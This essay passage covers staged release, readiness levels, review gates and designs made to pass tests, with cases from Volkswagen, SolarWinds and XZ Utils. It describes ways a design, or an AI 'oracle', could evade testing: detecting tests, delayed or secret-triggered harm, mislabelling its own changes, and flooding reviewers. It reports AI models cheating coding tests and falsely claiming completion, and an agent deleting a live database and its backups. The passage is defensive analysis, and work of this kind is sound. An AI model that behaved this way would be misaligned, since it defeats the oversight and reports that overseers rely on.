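Whether a staged release is worthwhile depends on how quickly attackers are breaking into machines. Suppose a company has a million machines, attackers break into 100 unprotected ones an hour, and a security update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that crashes every machine that installs it. If the company releases the update everywhere at once, the expected number of crashes is 1,000. If it spreads the release evenly over six hours, the expected number of break-ins is about 300. If it tries the update on 1% of machines for ten minutes and then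 releases it to the rest, the expected numbers are about 17 break-ins and 10 crashes, provided any crash happens within those ten minutes.

If attackers were breaking into 10,000 machines an hour, even the ten-minute trial would allow more than 1,600 break-ins, and an immediate release would be better. A break-in may also do far more damage than a crash. The need for speed is therefore a strong argument against long waits but usually a weak one against a short canary release. In Cloudflare's December outage, automatic alerts went off within three minutes. The company has since concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly.

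AI has worsened this conflict by finding flaws faster than people can safely fix them. In November 2026, three large American banks and an internal system at the US National Security Agency had outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to botched fixes for flaws that AI had found. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), the banks and the agency reportedly gave the same explanation. These accounts are much less detailed than the reports from CrowdStrike and Google, so it is hard to tell which safeguards were missing.

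As with laboratory escapes, small risks add up. If each fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, 1,000 fixes have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He expects the flood to subside as companies fix the underlying problems, and compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. That comparison fits planned interruptions better than outages that a fix causes unexpectedly.

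### AI-written changes in production

The November outages involved flaws that AI had found, not code that it was known to have written. Woodruff thinks companies are releasing AI-written code faster than people can review it, but concedes that nobody has traced any of those outages to such code. Microsoft ruled out AI-written code as a cause in its own case. After a newspaper linked Amazon's March 2026 outages to AI-assisted changes, Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of them.

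Statistics covering many companies are more worrying. Faros (2026), which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, they completed more work, but incidents in live systems per merged change more than tripled (up 242.7%).

This doesn't mean that AI-written code is three times as dangerous. Not every incident comes from a code change, and one change can be linked to several incidents. AI-written changes also tend to be larger, and if the average change had tripled in size, incidents per line of code would hardly have risen. Teams that adopted AI heavily may have been hurrying for other reasons.

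Other sources also link AI use to software problems, with similar limits. Google Cloud (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with less stable software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organizations have had outages caused by AI code. That figure depends on how organizations attribute outages, and interpreting it would require a comparison with outages from human-written code. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites an analysis of 470 proposed changes in which AI-written code had 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code, though reviewers may catch many such issues before release. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that most evidence on AI-written code comes from controlled settings, which reveal less about how the code fares in real projects over the following months.

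Safeguards seem to make a considerable difference. LeadDev reports that among teams that already used canary releases and contract tests before adopting AI, the share of changes that failed tended to fall. A contract test checks that two pieces of software agree about the data they exchange, so it could have caught CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values. Teams with such safeguards were probably better run in other ways too, so the safeguards may not explain all of the drop.

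A company that lets one AI write a program, its tests and its validator may repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. Someone else should write at least some of the tests, ideally from the original requirements and without seeing the code. Smaller changes would also help, because engineers can review them more carefully and more easily find the one that caused a failure.

A canary release also protects only against changes that go through it. Woodruff describes an AI agent that deleted a start-up's live database and all its backup volumes in April 2026, with one command that took nine seconds. No bake-in time could have helped, because the agent acted directly on the live system. Companies can prevent this by letting agents change live systems only through the staged release process, and by keeping backups where agents can't delete them.

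## Readiness levels and decisions to proceed

Cloudflare's release system can withdraw a faulty program automatically, but no automatic system can cancel a half-built factory. For most designs, people have to decide at each gate whether to proceed. Many organizations base these decisions partly on a score for how mature the technology is.

### The nine levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a score from 1 to 9 for how much people have demonstrated about a technology. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first scale, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA adopted a nine-level scale in the 1990s, and *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes each level.

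The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, illustrates the scale with an imaginary aircraft radio in *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). The example skips levels 1, 2 and 4, so the descriptions of those levels here follow Mankins's definitions.

| Level | The radio |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers report an effect that might help to carry a signal |
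| 2 | Someone proposes a radio that uses it |
| 3 | Calculations and tests of single elements, such as a circuit, support the idea |
| 4 | Some of the parts work together on a laboratory bench |
| 5 | Hand-built versions of all the basic parts work together, wired up on plywood |
| 6 | A generic model works in a laboratory |
| 7 | A radio much like the final one works aboard a substitute aircraft |
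| 8 | The final radio works in the intended cockpit, alongside the other equipment |
| 9 | The radio works on several test missions |

Technologies move up the readiness scale at different speeds. Terrain relative navigation, which locates a spacecraft by matching sensor readings to a map, was at level 1 in 1989 and level 2 in 2004, according to NASA (2023). It guided the Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars in 2021. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, took only about seven years to get from basic concept to airliners.

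### Gates that buy information

The management scholar Robert Cooper described the stage-gate process in 1990. His typical version has five stages: a quick look at the idea, a detailed study, development, testing and full production. Each stage usually costs more than the one before, so a company learns what it can at low cost before it commits large sums. At the gate before each stage, senior managers compare the results with criteria they set in advance. They can approve the next stage, end the project, put it on hold or send the team back for more work.

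Some of Cooper's criteria are pass-or-fail, while others are scored, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Safety should be pass-or-fail, because a large market doesn't make an explosion more acceptable.

The information from each stage is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose a pilot plant for the solvent process costs $2 million, the factory costs $50 million, and there is a 30% chance that the process won't work at full size, which would make the factory worthless. Building the factory straight away carries an expected loss of $15 million. A pilot plant that always revealed the problem would avoid that loss for $2 million. But if the managers would build the factory whatever the pilot plant showed, it would only add $2 million to the expected loss.

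Many organizations now use readiness levels to decide whether a project can pass a gate. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the US Defense Department expects level 4 at its first milestone, level 6 at the second and level 7 at the third. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that most leading companies wanted level 8 before they began developing a product. Even at level 8, a night-vision system was rejected by the team developing a new Jaguar car because it cost too much.

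### Ready but not safe

A readiness level records what a technology has done and under what conditions. It does not measure safety, which depends on what harm the technology could still do, including under untested conditions. For example, a team can reach level 9 without considering what happens if the cooling fails.

T2's chemical process would surely have been rated at readiness level 9 after 174 commercial batches, but the next batch exploded. Hazards can also take time to appear. Mankins estimates that reaching level 9 costs roughly as much as a launch and 30 days of operation, but liver failure took 9 to 13 weeks to develop in the last fialuridine trial.

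A technology can become more dangerous as its readiness level rises. People build it larger and use it in more places, so an unexamined hazard can do far more damage at level 9 than at level 4. Reviewers deciding whether a design should proceed therefore need a separate list of the ways it could cause serious harm, with the evidence on each. If nobody has tested for one of those harms, reviewers should block the design as firmly as if it had failed a test.

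### Maturity at the start and results at the end

For its 1999 report, GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies to judge, in hindsight, how mature each had been when a product or weapon programme adopted it. GAO had cost and schedule results for four of the products.

| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
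| BAT, an anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's new Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

Olechowski and colleagues cite a 2007 GAO review that found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 62 defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of development finished practically on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32% and delays averaged 20 months.

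Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, studied 28 NASA programmes. They gave each programme a readiness level by averaging the levels of its components, giving more weight to expensive ones, and rounding down. Programmes that began at level 4 took 78% longer than planned on average, compared with 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8.

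The delays also varied much more at the lower levels. At level 4, at least one programme finished almost on time, while the curve fitted to the worst cases implies a delay of about 210%. Maturity therefore predicts the average delay much better than the delay of any one programme. Dubos and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the schedule. For a programme planned to take three years from level 6, they would allow about 4.3 years for an 80% chance of finishing in time, assuming delays follow a bell curve.

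GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a fast route for buying weapons, meant to take at most five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on this route began with immature technologies, generally meaning readiness level 6 or lower. Of the eight such programmes still on the route, seven still had immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter began at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, but it is an updated version of a jet that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have gone fairly smoothly anyway.

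### Why the correlations don't prove that gates work

Easy projects may be more likely to start with mature technology. Suppose easy projects run 10% late and hard ones 80% late, whatever their readiness level at the start. If 80% of the projects that start at a high level are easy, compared with 20% of those that start at a low level, the high-level projects will run 24% late on average and the low-level ones 66%. A study would find a strong link between mature technology and shorter delays, even though holding a project back until its technology matured would not reduce its delay.

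GAO's comparison of four products has a similar problem, because both successes were commercial and both failures were military. GAO had chosen the companies for their record of fast development. It also acknowledges that changes in funding and scope contributed to the Comanche's delays. Managers who knew how a project had turned out may also have misremembered how mature its technology had been.

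Whether a project meets its schedule also depends on when the schedule starts. Ford began work on voice controls in 1983 and admitted them to the Jaguar programme in 1995, after they had reached level 8. The car met its schedule, but that schedule left out the previous 12 years of work on the controls, which were the most uncertain. Ford's approach still saved money, because only a small research team had to wait for the technology rather than a whole car programme, but drivers didn't necessarily get voice controls any sooner.

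Two military programmes in GAO's sample, the Virginia-class submarine and an amphibious vehicle for the Marines, began with fairly mature technology, and in 1999 both were within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. But mature components were not enough to make the amphibious vehicle a success, and the Defense Department decided to cancel it in 2011.

Research on the assessments themselves is mixed. Olechowski and colleagues cite one study that found no significant correlation between carrying out a formal readiness assessment and how well a programme performed. Another, of 37 weapon systems, found that guidance on technology maturity had a significant effect on schedule overruns. All these studies measured costs, delays or performance, so they provide no direct evidence that designs with high scores injure fewer people.

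### What the score leaves out

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organizations, including NASA, BP and Google, and identified 15 problems with readiness levels. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a later survey in which users considered the problems caused by complex systems the most critical.

One such problem is that people score components separately, although many failures occur where components meet. A machine with ten components has up to 45 pairs that might affect each other, and all ten components can score high before anyone has tested a single pair together. CrowdStrike's crash came from a mismatch between two components. A technology manager at BP told the researchers that many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years came from poor management of such connections.

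Some organizations give a whole system the score of its least mature part. This draws attention to weak points but can make the system seem less ready than it is. An engineering manager at BP said that new, untested valves could lower the score of an entire blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, to level 3, though a quick test in a pressure chamber might raise the valves to level 5. The score alone doesn't show whether reaching the next level would take a week or ten years.

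Scores are also subjective. A manager at the tractor maker John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will inevitably rate it higher than everyone else does. The person who knows a complex technology best is often the one who developed it, so organizations may have to choose between an informed assessor and an impartial one.

Readiness levels can also fall. Under NASA's guidance, a component drops from level 9 to level 5 if engineers use an identical unit in a different configuration, even in the same surroundings. Mankins wrote that an upgrade, such as a new engine for an existing launch vehicle, must start again at the appropriate level. People may not apply such rules to changes that seem small, such as T2's larger batches.

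### The F-35

The F-35, an American fighter jet built by Lockheed Martin, first flew in December 2006. The Defense Department ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, when nearly all the flight testing remained to be done. Planners expected computer models and ground tests to have found most of the serious faults by then.

More faults appeared after production had begun. In 2010, engineers repeatedly loaded an airframe of the vertical-landing F-35 on the ground to simulate years of flying, and found cracks in a bulkhead after about 1,500 of a planned 16,000 hours. In June 2014, an F-35's engine caught fire during takeoff in Florida. The pilot escaped, and the military grounded the fleet. Each such fault meant changing aircraft already built as well as the design. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said in 2012 that starting production so early had been "acquisition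 malpractice".

American law generally keeps a major weapon at low-rate production until it has completed realistic combat testing. The F-35 was not approved for full-rate production until March 2024, but the Defense Department kept ordering "low-rate" aircraft, and by 2019 Lockheed Martin was delivering more than 100 a year. About 1,000 were in service or ready for it by the time of the approval, which barely changed the production rate. The approval requirement affected what officials called the production but did not limit how many aircraft would need repairs if a test found a fault. An approval requirement meant to limit harm has to set a maximum number of units.

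Between 2010 and 2012, the department responded to bad results by postponing several hundred aircraft and putting more money into testing, but it found slowing down much easier than stopping.

### Why gates stay open

People often continue a failing project because of what they have already spent, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy, but continuing can also make financial sense. Suppose a factory costs $50 million to build and will be worth $60 million if the solvent process works and nothing if it doesn't. If a late test puts the chance of success at only 40%, the factory's expected value is $24 million. Nobody would start building it for $50 million, but a company that has already spent $40 million needs only $10 million more to finish, so it expects to gain $14 million by continuing.

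The damage a failure could do to other people doesn't shrink as the company spends more on the factory. If a failed process would cause $30 million of damage in the town, the 60% chance of failure adds an expected $18 million of harm. When everyone's losses are counted, finishing the factory costs $4 million more than it is worth, but the company still gains if it doesn't have to pay for the damage. Reviewers should therefore set the limit on harm before construction starts and not relax it because the factory is nearly finished.

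Schedules also create pressure to proceed. According to GAO, a weapon programme manager who asks for an extra year to solve a technical problem can put the next phase's funding at risk, and with it the whole programme. Accepting an immature technology may then seem safer to the manager. People can also fail to stop over much shorter periods, as when dosing continued at Rennes.

The people who judge a project may also depend on it. The F-35 has suppliers in most American states, so many members of Congress who vote on its funding represent people who build it. The Pentagon's testing office was more independent and criticized the aircraft every year, but it could not stop the orders.

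When a technology misses its required readiness level, some organizations issue a waiver. At BP this takes 15 signatures, according to Olechowski and colleagues. Each signer may assume that one of the others has checked the details. Requiring one named person to explain in writing why the waiver is safe might be a better safeguard.

As a result, programmes often end very late. In late 2025 the US Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

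Managers can make stopping easier by keeping an alternative ready. When a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia-class submarine failed to mature as expected, the Navy used an existing one and didn't have to give up the submarine. A NASA manager told Olechowski and colleagues that having such a fallback is good practice at the agency but not required.

### The case for overlapping stages

Waiting for each stage to finish can itself do serious harm. Patients can die because a medicine is delayed, and a weapon may be out of date by the time it is usable. GAO calculates that major American weapon programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a usable system. In 1999, it expected the F-22 fighter to contain almost 600 obsolete components while still in development.

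In 2020 the US government paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown that they worked. Suppose a vaccine has a 30% chance of working and would then save 10,000 lives a month, but needs a $1 billion factory that takes six months to build. If the factory is built during the trial, the money is wasted if the vaccine fails, which is an expected loss of $700 million. But a working vaccine would arrive six months sooner, which saves an expected 18,000 lives. That is about $39,000 per life saved, which most rich countries would consider cheap.

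This overlap risked money but didn't expose more people to an untested product. Companies stored the vaccine doses, and people outside the trials received them only after regulators authorized them. The F-35 programme did put people at risk, because pilots flew aircraft that hadn't been fully tested. A company in a hurry should therefore look first for work it can safely start early, such as ordering equipment or training staff, while still holding back wider use.

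GAO now recommends short cycles of design, testing and production, beginning with a basic version that users can try, rather than the one long sequence of steps it used to favour. But it still wants programmes to start with mature technologies and develop the others separately, so that one late component doesn't delay everything else.

### When revisions arrive faster than results

An AI can make the problem of lapsed scores much worse. Suppose the oracle sends the company a revised solvent process every week, and each stage of testing takes 12 weeks. By the time a stage ends, the version it tested is 12 revisions old. The company will never finish the stage if it restarts for every revision, but if it installs the newest version based on the old results, it will run a process that nobody has tested. If each revision has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that at least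 one of the 12 does so is about 22%.

The company can instead freeze one version for each stage and save revisions for the next gate. How often it introduces a new version can depend on the cost of testing. An automated laboratory might test a new recipe every day on a few milligrams, while the pilot plant takes a new version every few months and the factory once a year. If a revision corrects a dangerous fault, the company should stop running the old version at once, but it still has to test the correction.

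Some changes to a design do not require restarting the tests from the beginning, so the company's engineers can list which changes require which tests before the first revision arrives. A new ingredient, a higher temperature or a larger batch would mean repeating the heat measurements, while a clearer label on a valve would not. A design with a change missing from the list should go back to the first stage unless an engineer has shown that it can start at a later one. The oracle should not classify its own changes, because it could describe a major one as minor, by mistake or on purpose.

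The reviewers' time also limits how many designs can be considered. If they need a month to examine a design properly, they should receive no more than one a month, however many the oracle produces. If they haven't finished by the deadline, the gate should stay closed. Otherwise the oracle, or a manager in a hurry, could get a design approved by sending more material than the reviewers can read.

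The reviewers should not report to the project's manager or earn a bonus when it proceeds, and they need the authority to stop it. They should also approve a specific version for a specific number of reactors, so that nobody can expand a "trial" to the whole site. If reviewers have approved 40 designs in a row, the designs may all have been good, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. The company can check by occasionally sending them a design that has a known serious flaw and that it does not intend to build.

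## Designs made to pass the test

Even careful reviewers can approve a harmful design if someone made it to pass their tests. The sixth premise of staged testing is that a design doesn't behave differently because people are testing it. A malicious designer can make this premise false in three ways.

A design can detect some sign of the test, such as laboratory equipment, and behave well while that sign is present. It can delay harmful behaviour until the test ends, using a clock, a counter or a slow physical change. Or it can cause harm only in response to a rare trigger, such as a secret message, that testers are very unlikely to produce by chance. A designer can combine these methods, and people used them against each other's tests long before AI made designs.

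### Volkswagen's defeat device

American regulators test a car's exhaust by running the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Around 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and realised that it could not meet the emission limits. James Liang, one of the engineers, admitted that they then wrote software to detect whether a car was being tested or driven normally, according to the US Department of Justice. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

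Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust outside the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. The state's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, identifies the models.

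| Car | Nitrogen oxides on rollers | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | Within the limit, but about 10 times over it on hills |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it did on rollers. The road tests began with warm engines, which gave the cars an advantage because cold engines normally emit more.

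These results did not prove cheating. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, and an engine honestly tuned for one test may do worse elsewhere. California's regulator pursued the discrepancy, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device, after first denying it. By then it had been selling the cars for about six years.

On a long drive between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the emissions limit, but it stayed within the limit on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed, so a gentler road test might have found nothing. Thiruvengadam says luck played a major role in the discovery. The project had received about $69,000. The penalties reported in the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* were about 62,000 times that amount.

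### SolarWinds

In 2020 attackers hid code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. According to a report by the security firm FireEye, which Google Cloud now publishes, the code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. Then it began to fetch and carry out the attackers' commands, which could include copying files. The campaign may have started in the spring, and FireEye disclosed it only in December.

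A customer who tested the update on a spare computer for a week could easily have seen nothing wrong. The file also carried SolarWinds' digital signature, which is meant to assure customers that a file comes from the company and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The signature was genuine, but the attackers had inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the file.

Waiting longer helps less against an attacker than against a slow-acting drug. The drug's delay doesn't depend on how long the researchers plan to watch, whereas an attacker who expects a two-week trial can set a delay of three weeks. A longer delay is still riskier for the attacker, because each extra week gives someone another chance to find the code or replace the program. Testers can add to that risk by keeping the length of the trial secret. They can also set a test computer's clock forward a year, which may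 expose a program that relies on the date, but not one that waits for a message from outside.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool that many Linux systems include. In early 2024 someone with the authority to change it added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the tool. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two harmful versions to late February and 9 March.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that remote logins to a test system were using too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting faults. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He published his findings on 29 March (Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The backdoor became active only under particular conditions, and it could detect some of the tools that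 engineers use to examine a running program and stay inactive under them.

Staged adoption limited the harm. The groups that assemble Linux systems usually put new software into development versions first, and most users receive it months later. Freund wrote that few systems had adopted the harmful versions, and those that had did so "mostly in pre-release versions". If every Linux computer had installed the update on the day it came out, the attackers would have had about a month to use the backdoor before anyone knew of it.

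However, the early stages protected people only because someone noticed the backdoor in time, because it slowed logins. If it had added only five thousandths of a second to each login, it might well have reached the ordinary versions. The early stages also helped the attackers, whose first harmful version caused errors and crashes on some computers and whose second included changes meant to stop them. A malicious designer who can see the results of each stage can use them to improve the next attempt.

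We know about these attacks only because their concealment eventually failed. They show that evasion is possible and that people sometimes catch it, but we can't infer from them how often it succeeds.

### What clean results mean when the designer can choose

The rule of three works only if a design fails as often in the trials as it does in use. Suppose regulators had tested all 590,000 Volkswagens on rollers and every one had passed. The rule would have correctly put the failure rate on rollers below about 5 in a million, but regulators couldn't have used that figure to estimate the failure rate on the road.

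Testing can raise the share of malicious designs among the designs people approve. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 790 are sound, 200 contain honest mistakes and 10 are malicious. If the tests catch every honest mistake but no malicious design, people approve 800 designs. The tests have removed 200 of the 210 harmful designs, but the 10 that remain are all meant to cause harm, and their share has risen from 1% to 1.25%.

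A secret trigger can make a fault practically impossible to find by testing. If a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 20-digit number, a billion random tests have about a 1 in 100 billion chance of including that number.

A physical limit on harm, such as a blast wall around the solvent process, still works during the test. But a malicious designer has no reason to cause an explosion behind the wall when it could let the test succeed and wait for the company to remove the wall. It could also choose a harm that the wall doesn't stop, such as a slow-acting poison left in the solvent that the company sells to its customers.

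### The dispute over checking an AI's work

If a malicious design can pass every test, people may have to find the harm by examining the design itself. The AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about how well people could do this for a very capable AI's work.

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky considers an AI output powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He assumes that people can't produce such an output themselves, so an AI that can must know things about the world that they don't. Without that knowledge, they can't work out in advance everything the output would do. He expects a harmful output to kill everyone, so they can't check it by trying it either. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century who might correctly follow the plans for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

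Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the AI itself. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about a system that may be able to deceive its observers. Current models can sometimes tell tests from real use.

The main weakness in his argument is the inference that people who can't foresee every effect of an output can't check it. A check only has to cover the effects that matter. Someone may be able to verify each line of a mathematical proof they could never have discovered, and a chemist who can't explain how a catalyst works can still put an independent bound on the energy in the tank.

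Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects early powerful AI systems to contribute to large projects by combining many smaller tasks, each with fairly quick feedback. He rejects the idea that everything will depend on one decisive output. He also argues that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, running programs on a new computer chip to see whether it works is far easier than designing and manufacturing one.

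People could also have AI systems criticise each other's proposals. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently capable systems would cooperate against people. Christiano replies that developers needn't rely on the systems' motives, because training can select for a system that finds convincing objections. Such criticism could help a great deal, but systems with similar training may overlook the same flaws.

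The most serious objection to Christiano's view comes from Wentworth (2024), who argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that people notice only the flaws they know to look for. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it was worse than it needed to be in some way he had never thought to check. Someone who pays a contractor to write part of an app can see whether the app works, but will struggle to confirm that the code has no security holes.

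Defenders of Christiano's position can fairly answer that he said checking is *easier* than inventing, not that it is easy. But safety depends on whether people can complete the check. If a design would take human experts 10,000 years of work to invent and 100 years to check, checking is a hundred times easier, but a team of ten would still need a decade. Reviewers can protect themselves from designs that confuse them by rejecting whatever they can't follow, but they would lose some good designs and could still approve a design they wrongly believe they understand.

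Checking is also harder when the decisive experiment is dangerous. Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that nobody can verify that a superintelligent AI is safe by releasing it and watching for a catastrophe. Christiano's argument is much stronger for a chip, which is merely useless if it doesn't work, than for a microbe that might start a pandemic.

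Christiano's picture seems closer to the truth for most of these designs, such as a drug, a solvent process or a program, because people can divide the work into parts, test many of them and refuse the rest. Experience with AI itself also supports his case. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer researchers now expect to have to make AI safe on the first attempt, because companies have released models in small steps and corrected problems along the way. But people can correct only the problems they see. If a design's first failure would be intolerable, Yudkowsky's conclusion holds unless someone can verify the particular property that makes the design safe.

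### Passing the test without malice

Selecting designs by a test favours faults that the test misses, even if nobody intends harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, likewise expect that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers have no practice in spotting.

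Some AI models already try to pass tests without completing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite results for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may get harder as the tasks become more difficult to check.

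Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. "Does this reactor stay below 90°C when the cooling fails?" is a crisp question, while "Is this process safe?" is a fuzzy one. A company can protect itself by turning as much of the fuzzy question as possible into crisp ones, but it then has to judge whether its list of crisp questions is complete, which is also a fuzzy task.

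The company could also examine the AI that made the design. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. If the company had good evidence that the AI was trustworthy, it could worry less about hidden triggers in the AI's designs. But it would probably have to test the AI to get that evidence, and the AI might recognise those tests too.

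### Realistic and random tests

Volkswagen's software worked because the official test was unlike ordinary driving, so regulators can make evasion harder by testing cars in ordinary use. ICCT (2014), a report from the organization that had commissioned the West Virginia study, compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. By then, European officials were planning to add real driving to the tests new cars must pass.

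Dangerous designs pose a problem here, because every cap on harm makes a test less like real use. The company can reduce this problem by choosing a cap that the design can't respond to. A blast wall ten metres from a reactor doesn't change the chemical reaction inside, but a smaller vessel may. A program can often detect that it has no internet connection, so a convincing simulated network may be better than none.

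Testers can also choose the conditions at random. *An Assessment of Emissions from Light-Duty Vehicles* notes that European officials had considered "random cycles", in which the schedule of speeds would vary from test to test. If a hidden function responds to 1% of the conditions that testers might choose, 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of setting it off. Testers should choose the conditions after the design is final, so that the designer can't plan around them. Random tests are of little use against a trigger as specific as a 20-digit number.

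Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a harmful action that a designer needs to succeed only once. Suppose a program can't tell tests from use and takes the harmful action at random in 3 out of every million runs. The action has only about a 0.3% chance of occurring during 1,000 tests, but a 95% chance of occurring at least once in a million runs after release.

### Rebuilding and simplifying the design

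The company can treat the oracle's answer as a source of ideas and have its own engineers build something similar from parts they understand. A hidden function usually depends on precise details, so it is unlikely to survive if other people rewrite the program from a description of what it should do. The XZ Utils backdoor gives some support for this, because part of it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, and anyone who built the tool from that source would have left that part out.

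Rebuilding takes a lot of work, and Wentworth notes that describing exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. Rebuilding also fails when the harm is inseparable from the useful part. For example, chemists can make the same drug molecule by a different route, but it will have the same effects on patients.

A simpler design gives a malicious designer fewer places to hide something. The company could ask for several versions of the solvent process and choose one that uses only familiar catalysts, even if it yields 5% less solvent. Engineers can also remove one part at a time and see whether the design still works. If removing a part makes no difference, that part deserves suspicion, though it may be a legitimate backup. Choosing a simpler design means giving up some performance, and for some problems the only designs that work may be complicated.

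### Limits that stay in place

A designer who waits for the test to end gains much less if some of the test's limits are permanent. The company could keep the blast walls around all forty reactors for as long as it runs the process. It could also avoid conditions it has never tested. If the trial covered 200 batches, workers could strip and clean each reactor after every 200 batches, so that residue never exceeds the level reached in the trial. This would prevent the catalyst from detonating at around the thousandth batch, provided the cleaning removes all the residue and workers also replace the catalyst. It would not stop a control program that counts batches and keeps its count after the cleaning.

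Permanent limits also make the other tests more useful. Suppose a designer wants a program to injure 1,000 people in a million runs. Without a limit, a single harmful act might be enough. If a limit ensures that each act can injure only one person, the program has to act about once in every 1,000 runs. As long as it can't tell tests from use, 3,000 realistic tests then have about a 95% chance of exposing it.

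These limits cost money every year, and each uneventful year makes them look less necessary. After 10,000 clean batches, a manager may propose removing the walls, citing a record that would be impressive if the designer were honest. But a malicious designer would want to produce the same record, so the company should remove a wall only if it has learned something new about the process that shows an explosion is impossible.
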